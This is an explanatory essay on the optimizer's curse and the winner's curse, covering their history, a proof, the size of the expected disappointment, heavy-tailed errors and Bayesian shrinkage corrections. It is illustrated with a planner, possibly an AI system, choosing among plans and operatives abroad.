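# The optimizer's curse in choosing plans, operatives and reports

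## What is being asked, and the terms needed

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. It affects anyone who compares several options on imperfect evidence and picks the one that scores best, such as a company choosing investments or an intelligence service choosing sources. It happens even when nobody slants the estimates. Some estimates will be too high and others too low by chance, and an option is more likely to score best if its estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and argued that it was not well understood in decision analysis, the practice of ranking choices by their calculated expected value.

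### A planner at a distance

Suppose a planner wants to know what a rival government is shipping through a closed port. It has four possible plans and nine people abroad who might carry them out, none of whom it has ever watched at work. It has an estimate of how much each plan would deliver, based on maps, past cases and expert guesses. It also has an estimate for each person, based on their earlier reports and the opinion of the officers who deal with them. The planner chooses the plan and the person with the highest estimates. A year later, it learns that both delivered less than estimated.

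The first question is whether a planner that wanted only the truth, and whose figures were fair, would still overrate what it chose. Most people would look for someone to blame for the overrating. The planner may have wanted the plan to work and read the evidence kindly, an officer may have talked up a favourite, or the person abroad may have lied. But if overrating happens even without these causes, getting rid of wishful thinking and dishonesty does not get rid of the problem. The second question is how much worse the overrating becomes when the people the planner rates can also shape the evidence about themselves.

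The planner in this example could be an official, a whole organisation or an AI system. An AI system that relied on people to act for it would see most of their work only through reports, such as messages, photographs, invoices and one person's account of another. It could also compare far more plans and people than a human staff has time for, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of options. Better estimates would reduce the overestimate, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger. Two readers disagreed about this in the comments under Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, both relying on little more than intuition. One hoped that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would suffer less from the problem than people do. The other expected the problem to be about as serious, because the universe will always be more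 complex than any model of it.

### The terms

The true value of an option is what it would yield on average if the planner carried it out. Smith and Winkler define it as the expected value an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power (reprinted in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). A real study might cost $50,000 where the full calculation would cost millions. The value is an average because a sound plan can fail through bad luck. If a courier with an excellent record falls ill on the day, the planner's estimate was not necessarily wrong.

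Tani, writing on decision analysis in 1978, objected to the phrase "true value" on the grounds that such a value is subjective, since it depends on what the decision maker knows. This is a fair objection to the word "true", but it weakens the argument only slightly, because the curse requires only a gap between a quick estimate and the figure that a much fuller analysis would give.

A value estimate is the planner's figure for an option's true value, made from limited evidence. The estimate is unbiased if its errors for a given option average to zero before anyone makes a choice. For example, a scale that reads a kilo heavy as often as it reads a kilo light is unbiased, though every reading is wrong. If someone weighs twenty identical sacks on it, the readings will average close to the true weight, but the highest will almost certainly be a kilo too high. The scale is still unbiased, and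 the bias comes from selecting the highest reading and treating it as the sack's true weight.

Two different quantities describe how a choice turns out. Expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the one chosen. Say a planner picks a person whom it rates at 10 and whose true value is 7, when the best person available had a true value of 8. The disappointment is 3 and the regret is 1. If the planner had picked the best person, again on an estimate of 10, it would have had a disappointment of 2 and no regret at all. (Usage varies in the literature: Ben-Haim applies the word "regret" to the disappointment.)

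A prior is what the planner believes about the spread of true values before seeing the estimate for a particular option. An intelligence service that knows from experience that most new sources supply little of use has a prior that gives it reason to doubt a glowing first assessment of the newest one. A planner without such background knowledge has nothing to weigh the assessment against.

An operative is a human who acts or reports for a planner at a distance. Intelligence services usually say "agent", but in computing that word means a piece of software. A handler is the officer who directs an operative and passes on the reports, so the planner often receives its evidence second-hand, from someone whose reputation may depend on the operative's. A doubled operative, or double agent, appears to work for the planner while the planner's opponent controls what he or she does and reports. A fabricator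 invents reports, usually for money or standing, without any opponent's direction.

The last two deceive in different ways. An opponent who runs a doubled operative may let through a lot of true information so that the operative is believed when it matters. A fabricator only needs the reports to keep selling. Both kinds have fooled capable services for years. The optimizer's curse requires neither of them, since a planner whose operatives are all honest and trying their best will still tend to overrate the one it picks. However, an honest operative may err in either direction, while a deceiver's reports err in whichever direction suits the deceiver.

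### Four neighbouring ideas

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more favourably because one wants a conclusion to be true. The optimizer's curse arises without any such wish, but people often confuse the two. INFORMS's *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, the announcement of a talk for practitioners, describes executives who see new products repeatedly fall short and accuse the project evaluators of optimism. The same pattern appears when the evaluations are unbiased, so hiring more neutral evaluators will not end the disappointment.

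The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating the time and cost of one's own projects. The error is in each estimate before plans are compared, so it can mislead a planner with a single plan, whereas the optimizer's curse arises only with at least two.

Regression to the mean is the broader statistical tendency for extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones when somebody measures again. It applies to low scores as well as high ones, so the operatives at the bottom of the planner's list will tend to look better on a second assessment. The planner seldom notices this improvement because it acts only on the top of the list, where it encounters the optimizer's curse.

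The optimizer's curse is most closely related to the winner's curse, which arises in auctions where the object is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows how much that is. The highest estimate tends to produce the highest bid, so the winner tends to be someone who guessed too high. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes two versions. In the first, the winner pays more than the object is worth and loses money. In the second, the object is worth less than the winner estimated, which can happen even when the winner makes a profit. The second version is almost the optimizer's curse, except that in an auction many bidders estimate the value of one object and competition selects the highest bid, whereas a planner estimates the value of many options and chooses among them, with no rivals and no price.

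The winner's curse can occur even when bidders underestimate an item's value on average. In an experiment that Thaler recounts, Bazerman and Samuelson held 48 auctions of jars of coins and other small objects for business students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about two dollars on average.

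In principle, a planner could tell some of these effects apart by finding out how its rejected options would have done. If every estimate is unbiased, the errors across all the options add up to zero on average. The chosen option's error tends to be on the high side, so the rejected options, taken together, must have been somewhat underestimated. Under the planning fallacy, the rejected plans would be overestimated too. Planners rarely learn how rejected options would have done, because hardly anyone carries out the plans they turned down. Real organisations also probably make several of these errors at once.

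### How the idea developed

The problem has been expensive for the oil industry. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining bought virtually everything it had bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the purchases strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked there as a research geophysicist, told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, how the company tried to correct itself. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of success, the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, and Bill Campbell in the research department had already taken off about 30 percent. None of them knew what the others were doing, and the resulting bids were so low that the company bought nothing.

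Campbell and a colleague, Bob Clapp, then built a simulation of the bidding process, and Capen took over Campbell's part of the work in 1965. They advised bidding roughly 30 percent of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Many managers disliked this because it meant winning fewer leases. They also had little to fear from ignoring it, since the results of a lease often took five to ten years to arrive, and Capen recalled that by then the people responsible had changed jobs or been promoted.

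The term "winner's curse" first appeared in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971), by Capen, Clapp and Campbell. They argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be correct on average over all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. This is the same effect as the optimizer's curse, with the selection made by auction. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported the claim with a formal model and showed that it held much more generally.

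How badly the curse hurt the oil companies is less certain. Thaler compares two studies of the Gulf leases. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen followed 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with 62 percent of the leases dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and other assumptions, and concluded that the firms would have made money even if oil prices had stayed flat in real terms. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids. That calculation matters more here than the dispute over profits, because a firm can overestimate the value of what it buys and still make a profit.

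Brown described the same effect without an auction in a two-page note of 1974 on capital investment. A firm adopts projects with good forecasts and drops those with bad ones. When it later compares forecasts with results, it sees only the adopted projects, whose forecasts will seem too optimistic even if its forecasting was unbiased. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between a decision's actual and estimated results. A positive surprise brings some elation and a negative one brings disappointment.

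Smith and Winkler credit both of these papers with noting the effect without naming it. In their 2006 paper, they named it and gave a general proof. They also showed that the disappointment can be large, averaging 85 percent of the standard deviation of the estimates when there are three equally good options, and proposed correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior.

A year later, Rogard, Lu and Gelman (2007) reached much the same result while studying decision trees, diagrams in which chance events and choices alternate. In one of their examples, somebody in each school district picks the better of the available options, and an analyst then averages over the districts to estimate the value of the whole policy. If the analyst averages the same estimates that were used to make the picks, the result is too high. In a July 2026 blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician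 Andrew Gelman wrote that the two groups had worked independently. He thought Smith and Winkler's paper was the better one, and noted that his own had been cited three times in about twenty years.

Gelman also points out that, despite the name, the optimizer's curse doesn't imply that the optimizer is choosing badly. Taking the option with the highest estimate may well be the best anyone could do with the evidence at hand, and the mistake is to believe the estimate. That estimate affects how much a planner with operatives abroad stakes on one person's word and how hard it looks for a second source.

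## Why the best-looking option disappoints on average

Suppose a planner rates nine operatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, whom we'll call the winner. The operative who is truly the best may be someone else. Three facts about the winner and the best operative show that the planner should expect to be disappointed.

Suppose a planner picks the operative with the highest estimated value. The chosen operative's estimate is then at least as high as the estimate for the operative who is truly best. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best operative's estimate equals his or her true value on average. That true value is, by definition, at least as high as the chosen operative's. So the chosen operative's estimate is, on average, at least as high as his or her true value.

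### The proof in symbols

Let V(x) be the planner's estimate for option x, and μ(x) its true value. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. E stands for the average over all the errors the planner might have made, while the true values stay the same. Then:

E[V(W)] ≥ E[V(B)] = μ(B) ≥ E[μ(W)]

The expected disappointment, E[V(W) − μ(W)], therefore cannot be negative. The lecture notes by Ben-Haim set out essentially the same argument in two lines.

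The planner may rely on unbiasedness for B but not for W. B is fixed before the planner collects any evidence, so its errors average to zero. Which option is W depends partly on the errors themselves, so the errors in W's estimate don't average out. A commenter on Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* was confused for a long while because the result seemed to break a basic rule of probability, that an average of conditional averages equals the overall average. The commenter resolved this by noticing that the planner estimates the payoffs from samples, so the choice itself depends on chance.

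The proof assumes very little. The errors can have any distribution, differ in size between options, and depend on one another. Only the estimate for the truly best option has to be unbiased, so a planner that consistently undervalued all its mediocre operatives would still, on average, overrate the person it picked.

The expected disappointment is positive if there is any chance that another option will outscore the truly best one. This holds on average, so a planner will sometimes be pleasantly surprised. The proof does not establish whether the disappointment is trivial or ruinous, which depends on the number of options, the size of the errors and how much the options really differ.

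### How large the disappointment is

In a simple case, three options are all worth 0, and the estimates of their value have independent errors that follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to fall below 0 as above it. But the highest of the three falls below 0 only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and because every option is worth 0, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

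With two options, the higher estimate is their midpoint plus half the distance between them. The midpoint averages 0 and the distance averages 1.128, so the higher estimate averages half of that, or 0.56. For longer lists, the bell curve is symmetrical, so on average the highest estimate lies as far above the centre as the lowest lies below it. The expected maximum is therefore half the expected distance from lowest to highest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists that distance as 1.693 for three draws, 3.078 for ten and 5.015 for a hundred. Halving these figures gives 0.85, 1.54 and 2.51.

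The highest of n estimates stays below a level v only if all n of them do. If each estimate has probability F(v) of staying below v, the probability for the highest is F(v)ⁿ. For example, a single estimate has an 84 percent chance of being no more than one standard deviation too high. With ten equally good options, the chance that the highest estimate is no more than one standard deviation too high is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18 percent, so the planner overrates its choice by more than a standard deviation about 82 percent of the time.

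No simple exact formula gives the average of the highest estimate for every n, so people use approximations. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares about a dozen. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer one that works for anything from two options to a hundred million:

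expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This gives about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.0 for 30, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and only 4.9 for a million. The disappointment grows more and more slowly as the number of options, n, increases, and it always stays below √(2 ln n).

These figures are multiples of the standard deviation of the errors, so the accuracy of the estimates matters at least as much as the number of options. Suppose a planner estimates how many useful reports each of nine equally good candidates will supply in a year, with a standard error of 4. The multiple for nine options is 1.48, so the planner should expect the winner to fall about six reports short of the estimate. If the errors were half as large, the shortfall would be about three. A planner comparing a thousand options with these smaller errors would overestimate its choice by about as much as one comparing ten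 options with the original errors.

### What makes it smaller

Smith and Winkler describe options of equal value as, in a sense, the worst possible case. No amount of skill can separate them, so their ranking depends entirely on luck. If the options differ in value, the best one will often win on merit, without needing a lucky error.

Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values were evenly spaced, and varied the gap between neighbours. Their 2006 paper showed the disappointment shrinking much too quickly as the gap grew. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the figures after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed a problem, which Smith and Winkler attributed to an error in their simulation model. The gaps and disappointments below are in standard deviations of the estimates.

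| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Figure printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 87% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The correction matters in practice. With a gap of 1, the planner picks the right option almost three times in four, which most people would consider good judgement, but should still expect a shortfall of more than half a standard deviation. The paper's original figure was less than a quarter. The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim reproduced them in 2019, twelve years after the correction.

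Errors shared by all the options also reduce the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company comparing several ways to develop an oil field. Every estimate depends on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. If that guess is too high, all the estimates are too high, but no option gains an advantage over the others.

They illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the planner picks it. On average, the planner overestimates the chosen option by half the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the planner's estimate is right on average. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too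 high, and the planner overestimates every time. Opposite errors could arise if two operatives achieved something together and the planner had to guess which one deserved the credit.

Between these extremes, if the options have equal value and their errors are normal with the same spread, the expected disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, where ρ is the correlation between each pair of errors. A correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half.

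This is limited comfort, because the common error remains. Suppose all nine estimates rest on the belief that dock workers can get into the customs sheds. If they can't, all nine are too high by a similar amount. The planner still picks the same person, but the result falls short of the estimate by the full common error, plus whatever lucky error put that person first. Over many unrelated decisions, such common errors would average out. But a planner that relies on the same mistaken belief in every decision will make the same error each time, and it won't find the mistake by comparing its options.

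### When some estimates are less certain than others

So far, all the estimates have been equally reliable. In that case the highest estimate is too high, but it may still belong to the best option. If some estimates are much less certain than others, picking the highest does more harm, because it favours the uncertain ones.

A commenter under Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* showed this with boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first label reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine can be wrong by about 20 coins in either direction, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but the commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine boxes and generated the labels by adding random errors. All nine held fewer coins than the box marked 50, even though five of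 them had higher labels.

A simulation with thirty options shows that this result was not a fluke. The options' true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 100. Half are well evidenced, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The other half are speculative, with errors four times as large. Neither half is better on average. Over ten thousand runs, the option with the highest estimate came from the speculative half 93 percent of the time, but in most runs the top-rated option in the well-evidenced half was actually better. Choosing the top-rated option from the well-evidenced half every time would have gained nearly twice as much on average as choosing the highest estimate overall.

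Estimates vary partly because the options truly differ and partly because of error. True differences account for four-fifths of the variance in the well-evidenced estimates (100² out of 100² + 50²), but only one-fifth in the speculative ones (100² out of 100² + 200²). The highest of fifteen well-evidenced estimates averages about 194, and the true value of that option averages four-fifths of that, or 155. The highest of fifteen speculative estimates averages about 388, twice as high, but the true value of that option averages only a fifth of that, or 78, which is about half the true value of the well-evidenced winner.

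The result depends on the assumption that the true values of the speculative options vary no more than those of the others. If their true values were also four times as widely spread, a high speculative estimate would deserve as much trust as a high well-evidenced one, and the planner would be right to pursue it. Whether large errors make an option a bad bet depends on how large they are compared with the true differences among options of that kind, and the planner may know little about those differences.

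When a planner chooses among people, the speculative options are mostly those with short records. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an estimate of an operative based on two reports has about four times the error of one based on thirty-two reports of similar quality. Newcomers therefore tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the planner's ranking.

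The same thing can happen when the planner uses a statistical model instead of separate estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts how well different treatments work. The model is accurate overall, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst takes the usual precaution of splitting the sample. Yet the treatment the model rates highest lies where there are few data, and its actual benefit is zero. The model's average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the optimiser moves away from the cases on which that accuracy is based. This goes beyond the basic curse, since the model's error there is systematic and not just bad luck.

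The result is even worse if the least certain estimates belong to the worst options. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-n, in which a computer generates n candidate answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Their mathematics applies to any choice of the highest-rated option. If the errors are normal and their spread depends on the candidate's true value, then as n grows, the winner's true value approaches whichever value has the most widely spread errors. If that value is below average, the planner eventually does worse than by choosing at random.

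They confirmed this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In one failing case the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so a measure can rank options sensibly overall and still be badly wrong about the top one. A planner abroad might face something like this if the people with the least access to the port were also those whose claims were hardest to check.

### Errors that can be very large

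Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but not under some other distributions. Misplacing a decimal point, mixing up two people with the same name or inventing a report can produce an error of almost any size.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential as x rises. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. As a result, when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is most likely because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly big.

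Suppose a planner receives an estimate of 10 for an operative. The true value might be 0, with an error of 10, or it might be 1, with an error of 9. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. Both are extremely improbable, but the planner has very strong grounds for thinking that at least some of the 10 is real. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, an error of 9 is only about 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10. For an estimate of 100, an error of 99 is only about 1.04 times as likely as an error of 100, so with heavy-tailed errors like these, the planner learns less about the operative from a more extreme estimate.

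Kwa and colleagues prove this in general for estimates that are the sum of a true value and an independent error. They consider only the options whose estimate exceeds some threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of these options falls back to the average of all options, so choosing by extreme estimates eventually does no better than choosing at random. If the tails of the error are light enough and the true values have no upper limit, this average instead rises without limit.

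Gui and colleagues obtain a similar result for true values that do have an upper limit, and they add a case in between:

- With normal errors, the winner's true value keeps rising towards the best possible value as the planner compares more options.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it rises and then levels off somewhere above the average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of all the options, even if it rose at first.

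In the heavy-tailed case, there is therefore a best number of options to compare, and comparing more makes the choice worse. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the decline appeared within 512 candidates for Student's t-distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. It did not appear with 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is close to the bell curve, although the theory implies that it would with enough candidates.

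A planner may not be able to tell from its own experience which case it is in. Suppose one option in a thousand has a wildly inflated estimate. If the planner compares ten options at a time, about 1 percent of its decisions will include such an option, and it could go for years without noticing a problem. If it then starts comparing a thousand at a time, 63 percent of its decisions will include at least one, and that option will usually win. Gui and colleagues argue formally that results from a pool of a given size can't show that a larger search would be safe.

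Heavy-tailed errors also make the expected disappointment grow faster as the number of options increases. With normal errors and equally good options, going from 10 options to 10,000 raises the expected disappointment from 1.5 to about 3.9 standard deviations. If the errors instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a thousandfold increase in the number of options multiplies the expected disappointment roughly tenfold.

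### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, measure the error in a forecast separately from the cost of a wrong choice. They write about companies that test several versions of a product on random groups of customers and then adopt the version that did best, but their definitions work for any planner. They distinguish three quantities:

- The selective winner's curse is the planner's disappointment, V(W) − μ(W).
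- The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option, V(W) − μ(B).
- Regret has its usual meaning, μ(B) − μ(W).

The selective curse therefore equals the global curse plus regret. In the coin example, the planner picks the box marked 60 and gets 45, when the best box held 50. The selective curse is 15 coins, the difference between 60 and 45. The global curse is 10 of those coins, the amount by which the planner overestimated the best on offer. The other 5 are regret, the loss from taking the wrong box.

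Each part corresponds to one inequality in the proof. The first inequality implies that the average global curse is at least zero, and the second implies the same for average regret. Berman and colleagues derive the first from Jensen's inequality instead. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of a maximum can't be lower than the maximum of the averages.

The identity also suggests what went wrong in the 2006 table. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, the planner misses the best option 27 percent of the time. Its choice is then usually worse by 1 and occasionally by 2, so its regret averages about 0.32. Subtracting that from the corrected disappointment of 0.54 leaves 0.22, the figure in the paper. The same subtraction matches the other rows to within about 0.01. The original simulation seems to have measured the global curse, which leaves out the disappointment that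 comes from choosing the wrong option.

The two parts respond differently to the gap between options. When all the options are equally good, no choice could be wrong, so there is no regret and the disappointment comes entirely from the forecast. When the options are very far apart, both parts are close to zero. Regret is greatest in between, at around a third of a standard deviation for gaps of 0.6 to 1, because the planner can still mistake a worse option for the best one and the difference between them is large enough to matter.

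Regret depends only on which option the planner picks, not on the planner's estimate of its value. Berman and colleagues therefore expected uncorrected estimates to do well at minimising regret, since they use all the data to find the best option. In their simulations of two-option experiments, uncorrected estimates were the best guide to the choice whenever the options truly differed, even when another method estimated the winner's value more accurately.

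If the estimates are equally reliable, their errors are normally distributed, and the planner had no prior reason to favour one option over another, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. A higher estimate implies a higher expected true value, although the expected values differ by less than the estimates do. In the simulation described earlier, when all thirty options were well evidenced, the top-rated option was the best in a narrow majority of runs. In the other runs, the best option usually had the second- or third-highest estimate. The planner overestimated the value of its choice by about 25 percent.

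The more options a planner compares, the less likely it is that the top-ranked one is truly the best. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that two closely but not perfectly related measures tend to have different leaders, especially in a long list. But the leader on one measure will usually still be well above average on the other. For options like the well-evidenced ones in the simulation, a planner that compared ten would expect its choice to be worth 172 and would get about 138. If it compared a thousand, it would expect 362 and get about 290, roughly doubling both the shortfall and the value it gained.

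A wrong forecast still leads to a wrong choice when the planner compares the winner with something whose value is better known. Berman and colleagues describe companies that already use a well-tested version and try out challengers, most of which will be no improvement. An intelligence planner with an arrangement that works tolerably well is in a similar position. Suppose that arrangement is worth exactly 1, and the planner considers ten replacements that are all truly worth 0, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average 1.54 and, as calculated above, will exceed 1 about 82 percent of the time. Each time it does, the planner would give up the existing arrangement and be worse off.

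## How estimates can be corrected and what the correction requires

A planner that knows its highest estimate is probably too high can lower it before acting. Smith and Winkler recommended revising every estimate before comparing any of them, by moving each one towards what the planner expected beforehand, which statisticians call shrinkage. Subtracting the expected disappointment from the winner's estimate alone leaves uncertain options with their advantage in the ranking. The multiples in the last section, such as 1.48 standard errors for nine candidates, also hold only if the candidates are truly equal.

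### The shrinkage formula

If the true values and the errors both follow the normal distribution, the revision is:

revised estimate = a × estimate + (1 − a) × prior average

a = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²)

Both spreads are standard deviations. The error spread is how far estimates of this kind typically miss, and the true spread is how much the options' true values differ from one another. The weight a is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. It depends only on the ratio of the two spreads, and it is 1 when the estimates are perfect and approaches 0 as the errors become much larger than the differences.

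Suppose a planner's operatives have supplied five useful reports a year on average, with a true spread of 4. One candidate has a long record, and the error spread of the estimate is 2. The ratio is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and a is 0.8. The other candidate is new, with an error spread of 8, so the ratio is 2, its square is 4, and a is 0.2. The planner's estimates are 15 reports for the veteran and 25 for the newcomer. The revised estimates are:

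- veteran: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13
- newcomer: 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9

The veteran now ranks above the newcomer. To match the veteran, the newcomer would need an estimate of 45, which is four times as far above the average as the veteran's. Shrinkage also raises low estimates. It would raise a newcomer's estimate of 1 to 4.2, because a poor estimate based on so little evidence is probably due in part to bad luck.

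When every estimate is equally reliable, a is the same for all of them and their order doesn't change, so the planner makes the same choice with a more accurate forecast. When reliability varies, shrinkage can also improve the choice. In the simulation of thirty options described earlier, the uncorrected planner nearly always picked a speculative option. With the correction, it picked a well-evidenced one about 90 percent of the time and was as likely to underestimate its choice as to overestimate it. It also did better on average than a planner that ignored the speculative half, because a speculative option occasionally scored high enough to be worth choosing.

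### Why a longer list needs no further correction

The formula doesn't need to include the number of options, even though the expected disappointment grows with that number. Longer lists produce higher winning estimates, and shrinkage takes more off a higher estimate, so the correction grows automatically. For the well-evidenced options in the simulation, where a is 0.8, the true value of the chosen option averages 0.8 times its estimate whether the planner compares ten options or a thousand.

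The general principle made some statisticians uneasy. A Bayesian starts with a prior and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior, a revised set of beliefs whose average serves as the revised estimate. Dawid (1994), in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*, pointed out that the posterior is the same whether the planner singled out an option for its high estimate or for some other reason. The planner has already taken all the estimates into account, so learning which one is highest adds nothing. In classical statistics, the estimate must be adjusted for the selection, which also seems intuitively right. Dawid found the Bayesian position most troubling when the Bayesian's answer was nearly the same as the uncorrected classical one. He argued that the convenient priors used in problems with many unknowns often contain unreasonable assumptions.

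A planner that claims to have no idea what the true values are may choose a very wide prior, which assumes that they are far apart. Then a is almost 1 and the estimates hardly change. If the true values really were that far apart, no correction would be necessary, because the best option would stand out even without a lucky error in its estimate. The planner is disappointed because its options are much more alike than its prior implies.

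In his 2008 reply, *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, Senn also based his explanation on what the prior assumes. If the planner is certain of the average and the spread for this kind of option, the other estimates and how many there are carry no information about the one in question. Usually the planner is not certain. Suppose the best of nine newcomers from the same port has an estimate of 25. If the other eight average 20, the port is probably a productive place to work, but if they average 4, the 25 is more likely to be an error. The planner should revise the 25 differently in the two cases because the other estimates differ, not because it picked the highest.

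*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unbiasedness. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average over all the data that might have turned up, with the true value held fixed. A posterior average is "Bayes-unbiased", which means it is right on average over all the true values that might lie behind the data in hand. Choosing the highest estimate favours some data over others, so it undermines ordinary unbiasedness but not Bayes-unbiasedness. The paper adds that Bayes-unbiasedness depends on the prior being reasonable.

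### What the planner has to know

To use the formula, a planner needs the variance of the true values, but it sees only estimates. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of the estimates equals the variance of the true values plus that of the errors. A planner that knows the error variance can therefore subtract it from the variance of the estimates. One of the corrections Berman and colleagues test is a method of this kind, known as empirical Bayes. For two options with equally reliable estimates, the method squares the difference between the estimates, subtracts both error variances and halves the result.

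Suppose both estimates have an error spread of 2. If they are 10 and 20, the calculation gives (100 − 4 − 4) / 2 = 46 for the variance of the true values, so a is 46 / (46 + 4) = 0.92, and the higher estimate falls only to 19.6. If they are 10 and 14, a is 0.5 and the higher estimate falls to 13. If they are 10 and 12, the calculation gives a negative number, which the method treats as zero, and both estimates become 11. So the planner's estimate of how much options differ can depend on a single difference, which is partly luck. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is noisy when there are few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest.

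The planner also needs to know the spread of the errors in its estimates. It could compare old forecasts with what happened, but good records tend to exist where outcomes are easy to measure and the uncertainty was small to begin with, so its worst estimates are the hardest to check.

Misjudging either spread makes the correction too large or too small. Suppose the prior average is 0, the error spread is 50 and an option has an estimate of 200. If the prior spread is actually 50 but the planner believes it is 100, the planner revises the estimate to 160 instead of 100, which is still better than leaving it at 200. If the prior spread is actually 100 but the planner believes it is 50, the planner revises the estimate to 100 instead of 160. The corrected estimate is then 60 too low, whereas the original was only 40 too high, so the planner would have forecast better without the correction.

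Correlation between the errors matters because shared errors give no option an advantage. Suppose the true spread is 100, the error spread is 200, and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75. Three-quarters of the error variance is then common to all the options, and the remaining error, which differs between options, has a spread of 100. If the planner compares each option with the average of a long list, the right weight on the estimated difference is 0.5. A planner that assumed independent errors would use 0.2 and correct far too much.

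The formula also assumes that both distributions are bell curves, and it can fail badly if they are not. Suppose the true spread is 100 and the error spread is 50, except that one estimate in a hundred contains a blunder, with an error spread of 1,000. Bayes' rule then revises an estimate of 250 to about 197, close to the 200 that the simple formula gives. But it revises an estimate of 600 to about 6, while the formula gives 480. Without a blunder, an estimate that high would be so rare that a blunder is almost certainly the explanation. The planner should therefore prefer the option rated 250 to the one rated 600. If instead the true values have heavy tails, a very high estimate should be reduced less than the formula reduces it.

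### The objection that such priors are unavailable

In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Christian Smith argued that the Bayesian correction is often unrealistic. In his view, it replaces the hard question of how good an option is with the question of what prior to use, and in many cases any particular prior is very hard to defend. Smith worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and was responsible for its main cost-effectiveness analyses.

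Christian Smith's example was treating children for intestinal worms in places where nearly all infections are light and come from two species that cause few obvious symptoms at that level. The case for a large benefit there rests on extrapolating from a study with some odd features, done in an area with much heavier infections and other kinds of worm. GiveWell applied many discounts in making its estimate. Smith doubted that anyone could do this reliably, however careful they were, and worried about what happens when someone then ranks the estimates and funds the programs at the top.

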